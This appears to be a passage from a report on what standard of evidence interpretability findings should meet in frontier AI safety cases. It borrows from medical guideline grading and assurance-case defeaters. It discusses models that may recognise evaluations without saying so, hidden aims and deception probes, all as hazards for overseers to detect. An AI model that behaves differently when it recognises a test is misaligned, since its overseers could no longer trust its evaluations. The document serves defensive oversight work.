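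GRADE's levels transfer less well. They summarise a body of research on the size of an effect, whereas an interpretability claim often rests on one study by the company that wants to release the model. Interpretability also has no agreed starting point equivalent to a randomised trial. As BMJ Best Practice acknowledges, two people can reasonably give the same evidence different ratings.

### Should alarming findings face the same bar?

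Guideline panels normally avoid strong recommendations when the evidence is weak. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* lists five exceptions, all cases in which the panel would have little to regret if it turned out to be wrong. One is potential catastrophic harm. For example, the Endocrine Society recommended against testosterone for men with prostate cancer, even though it probably improves quality of life in men who lack it and only weak evidence suggests that it helps the cancer spread. Schünemann and colleagues take a similar view of animal studies, which do not reliably predict toxicity in people but should make a panel cautious when they show it.

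In a hypothetical example, reviewers think there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. Their search detects half of such flaws and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound models. Delaying the release to investigate costs $50 million, and releasing a flawed model costs $10 billion. If the investigation would find and fix any flaw, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw exceeds $50 million / $10 billion, or 0.5 per cent.

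Out of 1,000 such models, 10 are flawed and the search flags 5 of them, along with about 50 of the 990 sound ones. Only 9 per cent of flagged models are therefore flawed, but that is far above the 0.5 per cent needed to justify a delay. A clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 1 per cent to 0.53 per cent, which is still just above that threshold, so it doesn't justify releasing the model without a delay. Both results come from the same search, but the alarming one needs less support because releasing a flawed model does much more harm than delaying a sound one.

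This approach produces false alarms, about ten for every real flaw in the example. At $50 million each, they would cost $500 million. That is still much less than the harm from one flawed release, but people who see ten false alarms in a row may ignore the eleventh. Whether to delay also depends on the size of the harm. If the flaw would cost only $100 million, the chance of a flaw would have to exceed 50 per cent to justify the delay, and this alarm does not raise it that high.

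A developer can avoid some of the delay by running a second search first. If the second search's errors are independent of the first's, a second alarm raises the chance of a flaw from 9 to about 50 per cent. A clean result lowers it only to 5 per cent, still ten times the level that justifies a delay. Bringing it below 0.5 per cent would take five clean searches in a row, all with independent errors. A developer that wants to dismiss an alarm should therefore have to meet the same standard of evidence as for any other reassuring claim. The same applies to a developer that says it has found and fixed a flaw.

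Strict rules could also give a company an excuse to ignore bad news. If a researcher found signs of deception using one probe, one random seed and no dated plan, a rule that only compliant studies count would let the company leave the result out of its safety case. Similarly, in the bisphenol A dispute, agencies gave little weight to studies that had not followed Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). A standard should limit which findings can support a release, but it should not let anyone discard a warning because of how the researcher found it. The developer would then have to investigate even a weak warning, though the warning alone would not prove that the model is unsafe.

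Weak evidence can occasionally justify a protective step too. MAGICapp's example is the World Health Organization's strong recommendation of the drug oseltamivir for avian influenza. The evidence came from seasonal influenza, but avian influenza was often fatal and had no effective alternative treatment. By the same reasoning, a developer could add a poorly tested deception probe to its monitoring if false alarms took little effort to check. The developer would need much better evidence before relying on the probe to remove another safeguard.

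### Grading a claim by its doubts

In Assurance 2.0, analysts also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes three perspectives. In the positive one, the analyst builds the argument. In the negative one, the analyst looks for defeaters and tries to resolve them. The third covers the remaining doubts, which somebody has to accept before the case is complete. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) presents deliberately searching for defeaters as a way to guard against confirmation bias.

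Bloomfield and Rushby sort the remaining doubts into three kinds. Deductiveness doubt is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, evidential doubt is about the quality of the evidence, and interior doubt is about whether a logically valid step will hold where people will use the system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds contextual doubt, which is about outside conditions the developer does not control.

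The hypothetical study of the simulated office is a good test of the method. Its claim was that the model does not represent the simulated office as a test, and the developer wanted to conclude that the model's good behaviour there was a fair guide to how it would behave in use.

| Defeater | Kind of doubt | State |
|---|---|---|
| The probe may only be responding to the text | Evidential | Reduced: the probe scored 0.91 and a text-only classifier 0.83 |
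| The team excluded 15 transcripts after seeing the results | Evidential | Resolved for the main figure, which stays below the planned limit with them included |
| Four of the six analyses at layer 60 exceeded the limit | Evidential | Unresolved |
| The model may recognise a test and never mention it | Evidential | Unresolved: the controls include no such cases |
| The main result covers one layer and the claim covers the whole model | Deductiveness | Resolved if the claim is narrowed to layer 40 |
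| A model that does not recognise the test may still behave differently in a real office | Interior | Unresolved |
| Customers may give the model tools that the test did not include | Contextual | Unresolved, though monitoring after release would help |

An older way to summarise such a table is to count the resolved defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* describes the notation *x*|*y*, which means that the analyst has resolved *x* of *y* defeaters. The office claim would score 2|7. The notation does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater should add, and it is easy to manipulate. If the developer raised and answered five trivial objections, the score would rise to 7|12 with the serious doubts unchanged. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that even numerical measures of confidence can create an illusion of rigour. It proposes recording each defeater's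 severity and the reasons for raising or dismissing it, so that reviewers can check the reasoning.

The results at layer 60 outweigh any such count, and a claim narrowed to layer 40 no longer supports the conclusion about the model's behaviour. The study is valuable as an exploratory finding because it gives researchers a reason to examine layer 60. The narrower claim could also be one of several pieces of supporting evidence if the open doubts were listed beside it. A release decision should not depend on it until somebody has explained the results at layer 60 and tested the probe on recognition that the model does not express in its output.

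### Who accepts the doubts that remain?

A decision-maker can only meaningfully accept a doubt if they understand it. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose that the decision-maker sign a statement that they understand enough to make the decision. The statement would cover the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why the company is considering it over alternatives. The decision-maker would have to show that they can reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it, and say how it might need revising. One proposed exercise tests whether they notice the flaw in a plausible argument written by an AI system.

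Decision-makers do not have to understand everything themselves, and can rely on an expert if they give good reasons for trusting that expert. For each thing they do not understand, they record whether the decision depends on it. An executive may not need to know how a probe's weights were fitted. But the decision does depend on whether the probe can miss cases where the model recognizes a test without saying so. An executive who does not know that has to find out, justify relying on someone who knows, or not make the decision.

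In the RobotCorp trial, four people spent 12 weeks playing the roles of experts and decision-makers. They began with a proposal to use Gemini 2.5 throughout the company but could not build an adequate case for it, so they narrowed it to a coding agent for one team and added safeguards. Eventually they replaced the decision to deploy with a smaller decision to invest in controls and collect more evidence. While writing the statements, the team also found gaps in its understanding of its own case.

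However, the company was fictional, and nobody took the tests of understanding that the team designed. It remains unclear whether an executive who passed them would make better decisions. In a large company, a chief executive might rely on a technical head, who relies on a research manager, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues do not resolve how to justify such a chain.

Feakins and colleagues want frontier developers to adopt more of what other industries already do. Engineers in those industries identify hazards first, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record the remaining risk. A named "risk owner" then accepts that risk or spends more to reduce it. Their comparison is an aircraft, which is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it doesn't crash in tests. Under this approach, a worrying interpretability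 finding halfway through training would go into a hazard log and affect the rest of the training, instead of first appearing in a release document.

British safety law also requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they can stop only when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If blind tests of a probe cost $1 million and the hazard could cost billions, a developer would struggle to justify skipping them. The rule is harder to apply to the probe itself, because a developer that has not measured the probe's sensitivity cannot estimate how much risk it removes.

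Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into rigid rules, but they see promise in an AI equivalent of safety integrity levels, despite engineers' long-standing reservations about those levels. These positions are compatible if a standard sets how strong the evidence must be for each level of risk and lets developers choose their own arguments.

### Objections to setting a standard now

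Some researchers think the methods are changing too fast for a fixed standard. Lan and colleagues reply that general approaches such as activation patching, steering and circuit discovery are likely to last, much as good programming habits have outlived particular software tools. This is only partly convincing, because a list of checks for each method in use at the start of 2026 would have missed natural language autoencoders. But requirements about evidence do not depend on the method, and a blind test on known flaws suits a new tool as well as an old one. Lan and colleagues also say that nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice, which is a reason to begin with reporting requirements and set pass marks later.

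The cost of meeting the standard could favour large companies, a complaint that small laboratories also made about GLP. Setting requirements by stakes addresses much of this problem, because a small company that uses interpretability for exploratory work would need little more than a log. Blind tests and outside reruns would apply only when a release depended on the finding. Sharing safety cases would also help. Barrett and colleagues found that companies building on frontier models would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which developers do not currently provide. A small developer whose release depended on a finding would still pay proportionately more, and might need publicly funded test models or reviewers.

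False rigour is a more serious danger, which Lan and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical audit. Researchers claim to have found the components that a medical model uses to recognise possible heart attacks. The auditors collect the code, read the prompts, check the baselines and reproduce the main plots, and find no problems. They then notice that the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". A change to the model could raise that probability from 20 to 30 per cent while raising "not urgent" from 30 to 45 per cent, leaving the ratio between the two unchanged. When the auditors compare the two answers directly, several of the claimed components have little effect or the opposite effect, and the central claim fails.

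A reviewer who counted passed checks would have given that study a high mark. To prevent this, one serious defeater should outweigh any number of passes, and reviewers should have to explain their judgement. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) also scores a document's quality separately from the confidence its evidence deserves. High confidence requires public methods and meaningful outside challenge or replication, so a company could not earn it with thorough paperwork alone.

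Finally, developers may stop looking inside their models, or stop publishing what they find. If the rules apply only to companies that use interpretability, the easiest way to comply is not to use it. The best response is to base the requirements on what the developer claims. A developer that says its model has no hidden aims should have to answer the same doubts whether it relies on probes, behavioural tests or written reasoning, and any doubt it hasn't investigated would stay open. Looking inside the model would then be one way to resolve doubts that block a release.

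Developers need a separate incentive to publish. Samadi would give partial credit for redacted evidence if the developer explains what it has withheld and why, and little or none for work it does not report. Developers could also report early warnings to a regulator in confidence, so that unconfirmed results do not immediately make headlines. None of this would stop a company from avoiding research that might delay its release. To prevent this, a regulator would have to be willing to reject a safety case because the developer had not done that research.
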